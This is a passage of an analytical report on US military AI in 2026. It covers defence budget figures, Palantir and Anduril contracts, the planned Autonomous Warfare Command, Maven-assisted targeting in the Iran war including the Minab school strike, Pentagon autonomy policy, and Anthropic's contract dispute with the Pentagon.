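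Senate appropriators did offer the group more money through the ordinary budget in their mid-November draft bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the bill, *Defense, 2027*, lists an additional $3 billion for the group. If that comes on top of the $1 billion request, the group would get $4 billion, about 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted but nearly 18 times what it had in 2026.

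On 8 December the House and Senate released versions of the annual defence policy bill, with a total of $1.141 trillion, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). A policy bill authorises spending but doesn't provide the money. Congress had not finished any of its annual spending bills by the end of November, and a stopgap law was due to expire on 11 December, according to Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026).

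The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026) announced another stopgap, also on 8 December. It includes full-year funding for Congress, military construction and veterans, but not for the rest of defence. It would last until 19 March 2027, according to Smith's *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027* (2026). A stopgap normally holds agencies at their existing funding levels. Unless Congress makes an exception for the group, it will start 2027 with roughly its old funding of $225.9 million a year.

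The hardest bargaining in December was over munitions. *BGOV Budget* (Cohen, 2026) reported that Hurst put the need at $45 billion. *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported that negotiators were trying to combine money for new munitions with a halt to funding for offensive action against Iran.

### Why the total is rising

In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee justified a bill of $1,072.7 billion by citing the growing alignment of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also believed that American operations in 2026 had exposed low munitions stocks and an arms industry that could not produce enough. The committee included the Pentagon's slowness in buying new technology among its reasons, but did not attribute the whole increase to technology.

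The spending in the draft bill fits this explanation. It includes $47.2 billion for additional munitions and faster production, $42 billion for ships, and $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them.

The committee described the bill as the largest annual defence appropriation in American history after adjusting for inflation, but said it was only 3.22 percent of GDP, well below the Cold War average. Both can be true because the economy has grown so much. The first is more useful to someone who worries about militarism and the second to someone who wants a bigger budget, but neither shows how much the country needs to spend. A rich country could buy far more weapons than its defence requires and still spend a small share of its income on them.

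The administration's request is a better measure of how much AI contributed. The Pentagon asked for $440.9 billion more than it had in 2026, an increase of 44 percent. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group accounted for about 12 percent of the increase. Without the money for the group, the computing centres and the other two AI items, the request would still have risen by about a third. The largest part of the reconciliation plan was $113 billion for the defence industry, including $48.7 billion for critical minerals. Another $36 billion was mostly for repairing barracks and other buildings.

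The full request would easily have passed Wallace's threshold for spending growth in an arms race, 10 percent after inflation. If Coons is right that the total will be near $1 trillion, the budget will hardly grow, since the Pentagon had about $1.01 trillion in 2026. Even the full request would not have been enough to qualify as an arms race under Wallace's definition, which also required the rival's spending to surge.

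AI may have raised the total in a way these figures don't capture. Software that finds targets faster lets an air force use up its missiles faster, and replacing them is then a reason for a bigger budget. This could explain part of the munitions shortage, but the budget documents don't separate this effect from the ordinary demands of a war.

### Whether drones are replacing other weapons

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that if reconciliation failed, the Pentagon would make trade-offs against "exquisite weapons", meaning advanced and expensive ones. He asked how many of those it was "willing to sacrifice" for low-cost autonomous weapons (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). If the Pentagon made these trade-offs, AI would change what the military buys without necessarily making it spend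 more.

The April request showed little sign of such a sacrifice. The reconciliation plan that contained the drone money also included $6.7 billion for 53 more F-35 fighters. The Pentagon did propose to cut some crewed aircraft, including the E-7A radar plane and the Black Hawk helicopter, but the House Appropriations Committee restored money for both. Senate appropriators added 25 F-35s. Michael was also trying to win support for the reconciliation bill, so he had a reason to warn members of Congress that weapons they liked were at risk.

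The Senate committee did shift some money between programmes, but mainly towards missiles. It added $92 billion for its priorities, yet its total is only about $25 million below the request for the same accounts, so it must have found nearly all of that money elsewhere in the budget. One method was to pay for several ships in instalments, which freed money for munitions this year but left more of the ships' cost for later budgets.

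So far, the Pentagon has planned autonomy as an addition to its existing commitments, and it is a small item in the bills before Congress. That could change if Congress keeps refusing large increases, because the Pentagon would then have to choose between drones and jets. Michael has indicated which of the two he would protect.

A rival might worry about such a shift even if American spending stayed flat. LUCAS drones cost about $35,000 each, so $1 billion, less than a thousandth of the Pentagon's annual budget, would buy more than 28,000 of them, not counting crews, launchers and storage. Chinese military planners would focus on the number of drones and take little comfort from the Pentagon having cancelled a few fighters to pay for them.

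### What Palantir and Anduril have actually sold

Contracts are firmer evidence of commitment than requests. Toh and Ayoub compared contractors' defence revenue using federal procurement records. In fiscal 2025 two newcomers, Palantir and Anduril, received $903 million and $912 million, together about a fortieth of Lockheed Martin's $76 billion. RTX, the second-largest contractor, received $35 billion.

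But they are growing much faster. Toh and Ayoub calculated the median annual growth since 2016 of the 100 contractors with the most defence revenue in 2025. Anduril came first, at 143 percent, and Palantir fifth, at 54 percent. They also compared each company with the 20 contractors closest to it in size in the first year it earned more than $10 million from defence. Palantir's defence revenue grew from $15 million in 2011 to $903 million in 2025, and Anduril's from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million in 2025. Both far outgrew the companies that had started at a similar size.

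Anduril has grown by about 80 percent a year since 2019, which is extraordinary but well below the median growth rate of 143 percent. Very small companies can double or triple their sales with one contract, and the median gives those early years as much weight as later ones. The list of 100 also leaves out companies that tried to sell AI to the military and failed, so it can't show how the whole industry has done. On the other hand, some AI contracts are secret, so the revenue totals may be too low.

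News reports often give a contract's ceiling, which is the most the government may spend under it. The amount obligated, which the government has legally committed to pay, can be far smaller. Toh and Ayoub list both:

| Contract | Obligated ($ million) | Ceiling ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir: software for the Army, 2025 | 71 | 10,000 |
| Palantir: Maven Smart System, 2024 | 293 | 1,275 |
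| Anduril: Army headset, taken over from Microsoft in 2025 | 139 | 22,000 |
| Anduril: air defence for Special Operations Command, 2022 | 906 | 968 |

The ceilings add up to about $34 billion, of which the government had committed $1.4 billion. The Pentagon sometimes spends nearly all it is allowed to, as it did on the air defence contract. But the Army's agreement with Palantir is not a $10 billion commitment, because the Army may never spend that much.

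Toh and Ayoub are less careful about this in their own forecast that AI-related programmes could cost more than $75 billion. Their examples include the headset's full $22 billion ceiling and $25 billion for Golden Dome, a missile shield in which AI is only one component.

### How the spending could become hard to stop

Temporary spending can become permanent if the Pentagon makes it easier to keep a supplier than to change one. In 2025 the Army merged 75 contracts with Palantir into a single agreement that lasts up to ten years. This saves paperwork and may get the Army a better price. It also lets an Army office order more Palantir software under the existing agreement, while a competitor has to persuade the office to start a new purchase.

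Security approval gives established suppliers another advantage. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026), a Navy engineering officer, found that the armed forces routinely take three to six months or longer to approve software for their networks. If one service certifies a model, the others don't have to accept its tests. Hegseth wants new models within 30 days of release, and a company whose earlier products are already on the network has a much better chance of meeting that deadline than a newcomer.

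Companies can also depend on their competitors. Saildrone, which makes drone boats, and Shield AI, which makes Hivemind, both rely on Palantir for important parts of their technology. Palantir can therefore benefit when another company wins a contract. If the Pentagon wanted to stop using Palantir, it would also have to replace Palantir's software in other companies' products.

Traditional contractors have long spread their factories across many congressional districts, which gives members of Congress a local reason to support their weapons. Anduril has opened factories in Mississippi and Georgia and planned others in Ohio and Rhode Island. Its lobbying budget roughly tripled between 2020 and 2025, and Palantir's doubled. Suppliers also influence what the Pentagon will want next. In September Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of the technologies the military will need, and chose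 Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Anduril's co-founder Palmer Luckey and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House, to direct it.

Supporters of the new companies reply that competition will keep costs down. In his January memorandum, Hegseth told programme managers to require modular designs with published interfaces, so that another company can connect its product without the main contractor's help. If managers enforce this rule, the Pentagon could replace one part of a system without buying a whole new system. It has already shown that it can replace a supplier of AI models, having signed agreements with eight other companies after its dispute with Anthropic.

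Competition lowers prices most for products that many companies can make, such as small drones and, increasingly, language models. It does less to lower the price of a data platform that thousands of officers have learned to use and that holds years of their work. And a low price per drone doesn't guarantee a low total cost, because the Pentagon may respond by buying more.

The Army headset supports the competition argument only in part. The Army was able to take the work away from Microsoft after the company failed, but it kept the programme and the $22 billion ceiling. Competition did not force it to reconsider whether it needed the headset.

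AI is not the main source of long-term spending commitments in the 2027 budget. The Senate bill contains $40.6 billion for new multiyear contracts for nine kinds of missile, and the committee behind the bill warned that such contracts can tie up a growing share of the budget if there isn't enough annual funding to support them. The Pentagon presented its drone money as a one-time increase. The AI computing centres would be harder to treat as a one-time expense because they need electricity, staff and new chips long after the first payment.

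The government has also been slow to turn reconciliation money into contracts. Congress provided about $152 billion for defence through a reconciliation law in 2025, and almost a year later the government had obligated only half of it.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon has been building an organisation for autonomous warfare without waiting for the money, and its plans have changed quickly. Earlier in 2026 Hegseth announced a headquarters for autonomous warfare under an existing command, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July he ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems. On 30 September he announced a larger Autonomous Warfare Command, with a four-star commander and a target date of 1 October 2027.

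Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities". The Army, Navy and other US services recruit and train people and buy their equipment, while combatant commands use those forces in operations. The new command would do some of both, much as Special Operations Command does now. Hegseth said it would "fuse procurement with operations", so that a unit whose drones fail against enemy jamming could work directly with engineers on a fix and buy the improved version. Ukrainian units already work roughly this way.

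A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Its leaders are Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Hegseth named the project after the 1415 battle in which English archers with cheap longbows beat a larger French army in expensive armour. The comparison fits the case for cheap drones, but Vincent pointed out that France went on to win the war.

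On 30 November, West and Strasiser issued a schedule for discussing the command's proposed powers with Congress by the end of December and sending Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January. The Pentagon is also creating robotics career paths in each of the armed forces. These may outlast a single year's budget, because officers whose promotions depend on autonomous weapons will have a personal interest in the military having more of them.

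A new combatant command needs legislation, and Congress had not passed any by early December. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress doesn't act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He could probably create a large headquarters that way, but only Congress can give it the billions it would need to buy drones on the scale he wants.

Even a poorly funded command would change budget debates inside the Pentagon. The Army, Navy and Air Force each have a four-star officer to defend their tanks, ships and jets when budgets are tight. Autonomous weapons would have one too, and Michael's trade-offs would be easier to carry out. Such a command could still be abolished. The Pentagon closed Joint Forces Command in 2011 to save money, but only after it had run for twelve years.

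## AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

US forces relied heavily on AI to choose targets in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Their main tool was the Maven Smart System, Palantir's decision-support software. On 9 March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that Maven would become a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. Critics fear that such software leads militaries to use more force, while supporters think it makes strikes more accurate.

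### How Maven works

The satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one person would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The information was also once spread across separate systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said staff spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

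Maven puts the data in one place. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown a lot. The sources include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Suppose a drone films the missile launcher on the valley road:

1. A computer-vision program, trained to recognise military equipment, draws a yellow box around the launcher on an analyst's screen.
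2. The analyst confirms or corrects the label.
3. An officer selects the launcher as a target.
4. Maven proposes aircraft or missiles that could attack it and ranks them by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. The officer picks one and orders the strike from the same screen.
6. Drones or satellites film the result so that analysts can judge the damage.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that this work used to take eight or nine systems and that people moved the information between them by hand.

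Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the longer process that fixed sites such as bases usually go through. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a "no strike" list of buildings such as schools. Specialists match each target with a weapon, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, and planners turn the results into orders for the units that will attack. Maven speeds up several of these steps. Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target, but an officer may know a site only from its entry in the database.

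### What a language model adds

Maven, which could already recognise objects and combine data, gained a language model, Anthropic's Claude, in late 2024. Staff can now question the system in ordinary English. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that commanders can ask for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and have the system rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

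Defense One described a smaller role for Claude, reporting that it helps Maven's other programs work together but does not recommend targets directly. The difference may matter little in practice, because an officer with a thousand entries to review will probably start at the top. The program that orders the list therefore affects which sites the officer considers first, even if another program supplied the entries.

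CSIS cites an anonymous intelligence official who thought that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it another five times faster. The best public test, a set of exercises in 2023 and 2024, took place before language models were in wide use. About 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Such exercises are a good test of speed, but they don't reliably show whether the team would avoid hitting a real school.

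Claude may not have been the only language model involved. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the Trump administration, while defending an Elon Musk data center in a federal lawsuit, disclosed that it had used Musk's AI to enable strikes on Iran. By then, the Pentagon was trying to replace Claude after its dispute with Anthropic.

### More than 1,000 targets in a day

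CSIS states that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times as many as was possible before Maven. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek article (O'Connor, 2026), gives the same total but describes the attack as a joint American and Israeli one. According to Klare, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets the United States had struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. This fits another CSIS estimate, reported by Al-Monitor (2026), that the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

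It is hard to tell how much Maven contributed to this. In 1991 the American-led coalition attacked about 150 targets in the first 24 hours of its air war against Iraq, but most of its bombs were unguided, and aircraft often dropped many of them on one target. A modern bomber can carry dozens of guided bombs and aim each at a different target. Guided bombs would have raised the total even if staff had still planned the attack on paper.

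Most of the praise for Maven's contribution came from its users and its maker, Palantir. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI helped American leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) reported that Palantir's Shyam Sankar called the war the first large combat operation that was "really driven" by AI. But when Al-Monitor covered Maven in April, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance.

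### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. O'Connor put the death toll at 156, including 120 children. The conflict research group Airwars identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. Egypt Independent reported that Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

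The school building was once part of the neighboring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that walls and separate entrances cut the school off from the base by 2017, and that a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, but American databases still listed the site as military. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the strike's planners never saw the note. A letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Kaine complained that the military had kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target.

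In March, officials mostly blamed people for the school strike. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, and that Central Command officers had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also relied on sources who said the software was not at fault.

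In July three sources told CNN that the military's target-development platform had given repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). In September officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven. Some of them had expected it to flag stale or contradictory records, though Torpey notes that nobody seems to know why. Work on target lists that once took hours had taken minutes. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) summarised the reported findings as a combination of old intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI.

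The March and September accounts are compatible. People had already mislabeled the school in the database when staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates. Maven then recommended it as a target for the first day, which helped people act on the mistake quickly. As far as anyone has reported, Maven's computer vision did not mistake the school for a barracks.

The July account is harder to reconcile with the one from September. If the platform was warning officers about old data, they had no reason to think that silence meant the data were sound. The warnings may have come from a different program, or some officers may have dismissed them while others later in the process assumed that someone had checked the data. The remedy depends on which happened, because more automatic warnings would do little good if officers ignore the ones they already get.

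Palantir told Bloomberg there was no evidence its software was at fault and that it "is not responsible for the underlying data". This is a reasonable defence against the charge that Maven malfunctioned, but a weaker one against the charge that it made acting on a bad record easier. After the strike Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some already. The Pentagon could presumably have asked for such features before the war, but Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for them.

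Claude's role in the strike, if any, is even less clear. Klare wrote in May that it was unclear whether AI had played any role. If Defense One is right that Claude does not recommend targets directly, Claude is unlikely to be the source of the mistake.

The Pentagon had also removed people whose job was to catch such mistakes. Its civilian harm staff fell by roughly 90 percent in recent years, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. According to Torpey, no one on these teams reviewed the site before the missiles were launched. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards".

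### Missing findings

The Pentagon had not published its findings on the Iran school strike by 26 November, according to O'Connor. Investigators had submitted a report to Central Command in April, and a US official told CNN that the need to examine failures going back years had caused the delay since then, Egypt Independent reported. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to hold them back until after the 3 November midterm elections. A congressional proposal would freeze 75 percent of Hegseth's travel budget until Congress receives a set of reports, including the one on the strike, according to Truthdig's *Release the Minab Report*.

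President Trump said in March that he thought Iran had bombed the school. He later told Fox News that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. The anonymous officials who described the Pentagon's review contradict him on both points, but without the report outsiders can't check what those officials said about Maven.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because American forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and attacked anyway. Human Rights Watch (2026) had concluded in March that the military "clearly" failed to take all feasible precautions, whether or not it meant to hit a school.

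Truthdig raises the possibility that the strike was deliberate, since the missiles spared a clinic that had opened in the same complex barely a year earlier. Old data could also explain this, because a target list made before the clinic opened would have included the old base building but not the clinic.

### How long a reviewer has

Simple arithmetic shows how speed affects human review. Suppose a headquarters has 20 reviewers, as many people as the targeting cell in the Maven exercises. They work 12-hour shifts, so ten are always on duty. Each target needs only one reviewer, and the reviewers do no other work. Together they have 14,400 minutes a day for review (10 × 24 × 60).

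| Workload | Review time per target |
|---|---|
| 340 targets a day, the average over the first 38 days | 42 minutes |
| 1,000 targets a day, as in the first 24 hours | 14 minutes |
| 1,000 targets an hour | 36 seconds |

The last row uses a claim by Vice Admiral Whitworth, former director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes him alongside an Israeli intelligence source who spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system picked out in Gaza and felt he added nothing except "a stamp of approval".

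The Pentagon hasn't said how many people reviewed targets in the Iran war, so the real times could be much longer or shorter than those in the table. If two reviewers had to check every target, each time would halve.

In 14 minutes, a reviewer could have looked up the Minab site on Google Maps or found a recent satellite image. That would probably have raised a doubt but not settled it, since that might have required ordering new images and waiting for another agency to answer. With hundreds of targets left to check, a reviewer who trusts the database may not look for reasons to doubt it.

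The United States also chose when the war would start. If the same 20 people had spent the previous 30 days on the 1,000 opening targets, they would have had more than seven hours for each. According to Bloomberg's sources, the administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, and the pace left less time for additional confirmation. The shortage of time therefore resulted at least partly from a political decision, though Maven made it seem manageable.

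With 2,000 people working the same shifts, the 2003 cell would have had 24 hours of staff time for each of 1,000 targets. If Cukor was right that only 3 percent of staff time went on analysis, each target would have received 43 minutes of it. If Maven did all the gathering, a team of 60 could give every target the same 43 minutes with 97 percent fewer people. Cutting the team further, to 20, would save little more in wages but remove two thirds of the time for analysis.

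### Whether faster targeting leads to more force

Before Maven, a general who wanted to hit 1,000 targets in a day needed a huge staff or long preparation. If software makes each target easier to find and process, commanders can order more strikes, and some of them probably will. Airwars found that the bombing in Iran hit far more sites in its first days than any recent American or Israeli campaign. A system that analyzes damage reports and produces a new list in minutes also removes a pause in which someone might have asked whether to continue.

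Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks American leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. In July Admiral Cooper told Washington that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted", according to sources cited by O'Connor.

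Cooper's remark can also be used against the critics' argument. If AI could always find something more to bomb, Cooper should not have run out of targets. Within three weeks, the daily pace had dropped to less than half the first day's total, although Maven could presumably process as many targets as before. Something else must have limited the pace, such as the supply of missiles or the number of sites worth attacking.

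Heavy bombing also long predates AI. Curtis LeMay, an American air force general, made a similar complaint about a lack of targets during the Korean War. According to Defense One, the effort to find targets faster than an enemy can respond dates back to the Vietnam War and Cold War nuclear planning. An administration that wanted an overwhelming first day of strikes in 2026 would have tried to achieve it with whatever tools it had.

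The war is therefore fairly good evidence that AI let the United States attack more targets at the start, but much weaker evidence that it increased the total over the whole campaign. Commanders may have worked through roughly the same list of targets in less time.

### Whether better data spares civilians

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March that America could now target "more precisely, more accurately, more quickly", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO* (2026). There is a sensible argument for this claim, since Maven can show civilian areas on the same map as targets and a computer doesn't get tired. The Decoder reported that some targeting experts want automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps, which would send anything odd to a person. Such a check might well have saved the children in Minab. By November Palantir was emphasising civilian protection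 in its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

People also make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. Lewis told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

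A lower error rate can still mean more civilian deaths if the number of strikes rises enough. Suppose a force makes 100 strikes a day and 2 percent hit a civilian site by mistake. That is two mistakes a day. If AI halves the error rate but allows 1,000 strikes a day, there will be ten. But if the force would have attacked the same 1,000 targets anyway, only more slowly, it would have made twenty mistakes, and AI has prevented ten of them. Whether AI spares civilians therefore depends partly on whether it increases the total number of strikes, which is unsettled.

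Nobody has measured the real error rates of AI-assisted targeting. The public tests of Maven are at least two years old. They found that it recognised objects in pictures less reliably than soldiers did, but object recognition was not the problem in Minab. A proper comparison would need records of similar strikes planned with and without AI, which the US military doesn't seem to keep.

An earlier case shows how hard it can be to establish whether AI was used in a particular strike. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said computer vision had helped find the targets. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing near a parked car, and the military later accepted that it had killed a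 civilian. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had been involved, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described.

American forces also reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro, but one raid provides little evidence about error rates. Better records would not be hard to keep, because the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence, which a headquarters could copy into the file on each strike.

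## Whether US rules restrain military AI

After the 2024 strikes in Iraq, the US military could not say whether AI had helped find a particular target. In June 2026 a Senate committee proposed that the Pentagon keep records of how its autonomous and AI systems select targets. The committee wanted to write into law rules that exist mainly as Pentagon policy. The Defense Secretary can rewrite that policy, so it restrains officers and officials only as long as their superiors want it to. A law would also bind the Secretary, but Congress "has done very little" on military AI, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026).

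### Which weapons need senior review

The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires two rounds of senior review for certain autonomous weapons but does not ban any weapon. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff conduct the first review before formal development. In the second, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

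The Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from this review and leaves some systems out of the directive altogether. In practice the rules work like this:

| System and use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LUCAS drone sent to coordinates that an officer chose | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Phalanx gun on a crewed ship, with an operator supervising | No | It defends against sudden attack and fires only at objects |
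| Supervised gun that protects a drone boat from other drones | No | The directive also exempts the defence of uncrewed vehicles |
| Microwave device that picks out vehicles and stalls their engines | No | It is non-lethal and acts on objects |
| Maven recommending a target | No | It is not a weapon |
| Loitering munition sent to attack any launcher of one type in a valley | Yes | It selects its own targets |
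| Gun that guards a base by firing at people without approval | Yes | The exemption for defences covers only attacks on objects |

LUCAS and Maven, the best-known new systems of the Iran war, therefore both fall outside the review. The directive still requires realistic tests and a legal review for LUCAS, as for any semi-autonomous weapon. It does not address Maven, although a decision-support system can influence far more strikes than a single type of drone.

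Suppose the Pentagon wants to turn a LUCAS swarm into an autonomous weapon by letting it attack launchers it finds on the way. The directive sets out what should happen next:

1. Before development, the three officials check the design. The drones must finish their attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask an operator. The officials also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
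2. Testers try the swarm in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody expected.
3. Before fielding, the officials check the test results and the training. Operators must be able to switch the system off, and engineers must be able to reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves.
4. If engineers later make a substantial change to the algorithms, the kinds of target or the places of use, the review starts again.

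CSIS described the 2012 version of this process as "incredibly rigorous", but it is hard to know whether that is true in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told the trade publication Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for a review or officials had waived it. An expert told the same outlet that the 2023 version makes approval easier because it states more clearly what requirements a weapon must meet.

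The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review if the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries requests it in a case of "urgent military need", a phrase the directive does not define. The general duties to test the weapon, have lawyers examine it and leave room for human judgment would remain, but senior officials would no longer have to verify that anyone had carried them out. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board, which can set aside the Pentagon's own rules, could perhaps waive those duties too.

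All the reviewers work for the Pentagon, so the review depends on how much caution the Pentagon's leaders want, and Hegseth has told them to value speed. As under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael has a say before development, and he also campaigned for the drone budget. This isn't improper, and an official who wants drones also has a reason to reject ones that don't work.

### Why nobody has to approve each shot

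The directive's central rule, the human judgment standard, requires only "appropriate levels" of judgment. It can't require a person to approve every shot, because the same directive permits autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center explains that broader decisions about where and how to use a weapon may be enough.

In the example of the loitering munition in the valley, an officer checks that the road is closed to civilians, limits the weapon's targets to one type of launcher and lets it operate for two hours. These are judgments about the use of force, and they could satisfy the standard. But if a civilian lorry that resembles a launcher drives in after an hour, the officer's judgments will not protect the driver unless somebody is watching and can intervene.

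The flexible wording is useful when a ship's crew has only seconds to stop a dozen missiles, because having to approve each shot could sink the ship. But the directive already treats such defences separately, so the Pentagon could require individual approval for attacks on land and keep an exception for ships. Human Rights Watch complained that the 2023 revision left key terms ambiguous. The ambiguity is convenient for commanders, since it is hard to prove that a level of judgment was not "appropriate".

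The glossary is also more permissive than the main text might suggest. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Any army has to accept some risk of error, but the directive gives no number and doesn't specify who decides what is acceptable.

Trump's June order set an early September deadline for updating the directive. In late July, Tan was still urging the Pentagon to update the definitions, and no new version appears to have been published by early December. The 2023 text can stay in force until January 2033 unless the Pentagon replaces it. A revision could tighten or loosen the rules, and the order's emphasis on faster adoption makes loosening at least as likely as tightening.

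### The dispute with Anthropic

A company can also restrain the Pentagon by refusing to sell its product for certain purposes. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, under terms that forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted these terms for more than a year. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

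The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The limits also did not rule out Claude's work in Maven, where officers selected the targets.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft terms with Michael. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI allows new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated.

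The dispute then became public and moved quickly:

- 24 February 2026: Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable" but gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.
- 26 February: Amodei refused.
- 27 February: Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.
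- 6 March: The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts three days later.
- 8 April: An appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision while it considered the case.
- 1 May: The Pentagon announced its agreements with eight other companies for classified networks.
- Mid-July: The Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September. It withdrew the instruction within a month.
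- 27 August: A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic.
- 25 September: The appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon.
- 13 October: Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

The supply chain label is for companies whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage. It was an odd choice for Anthropic, because Hegseth had just considered using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude, which would have meant treating Claude as essential to national security.

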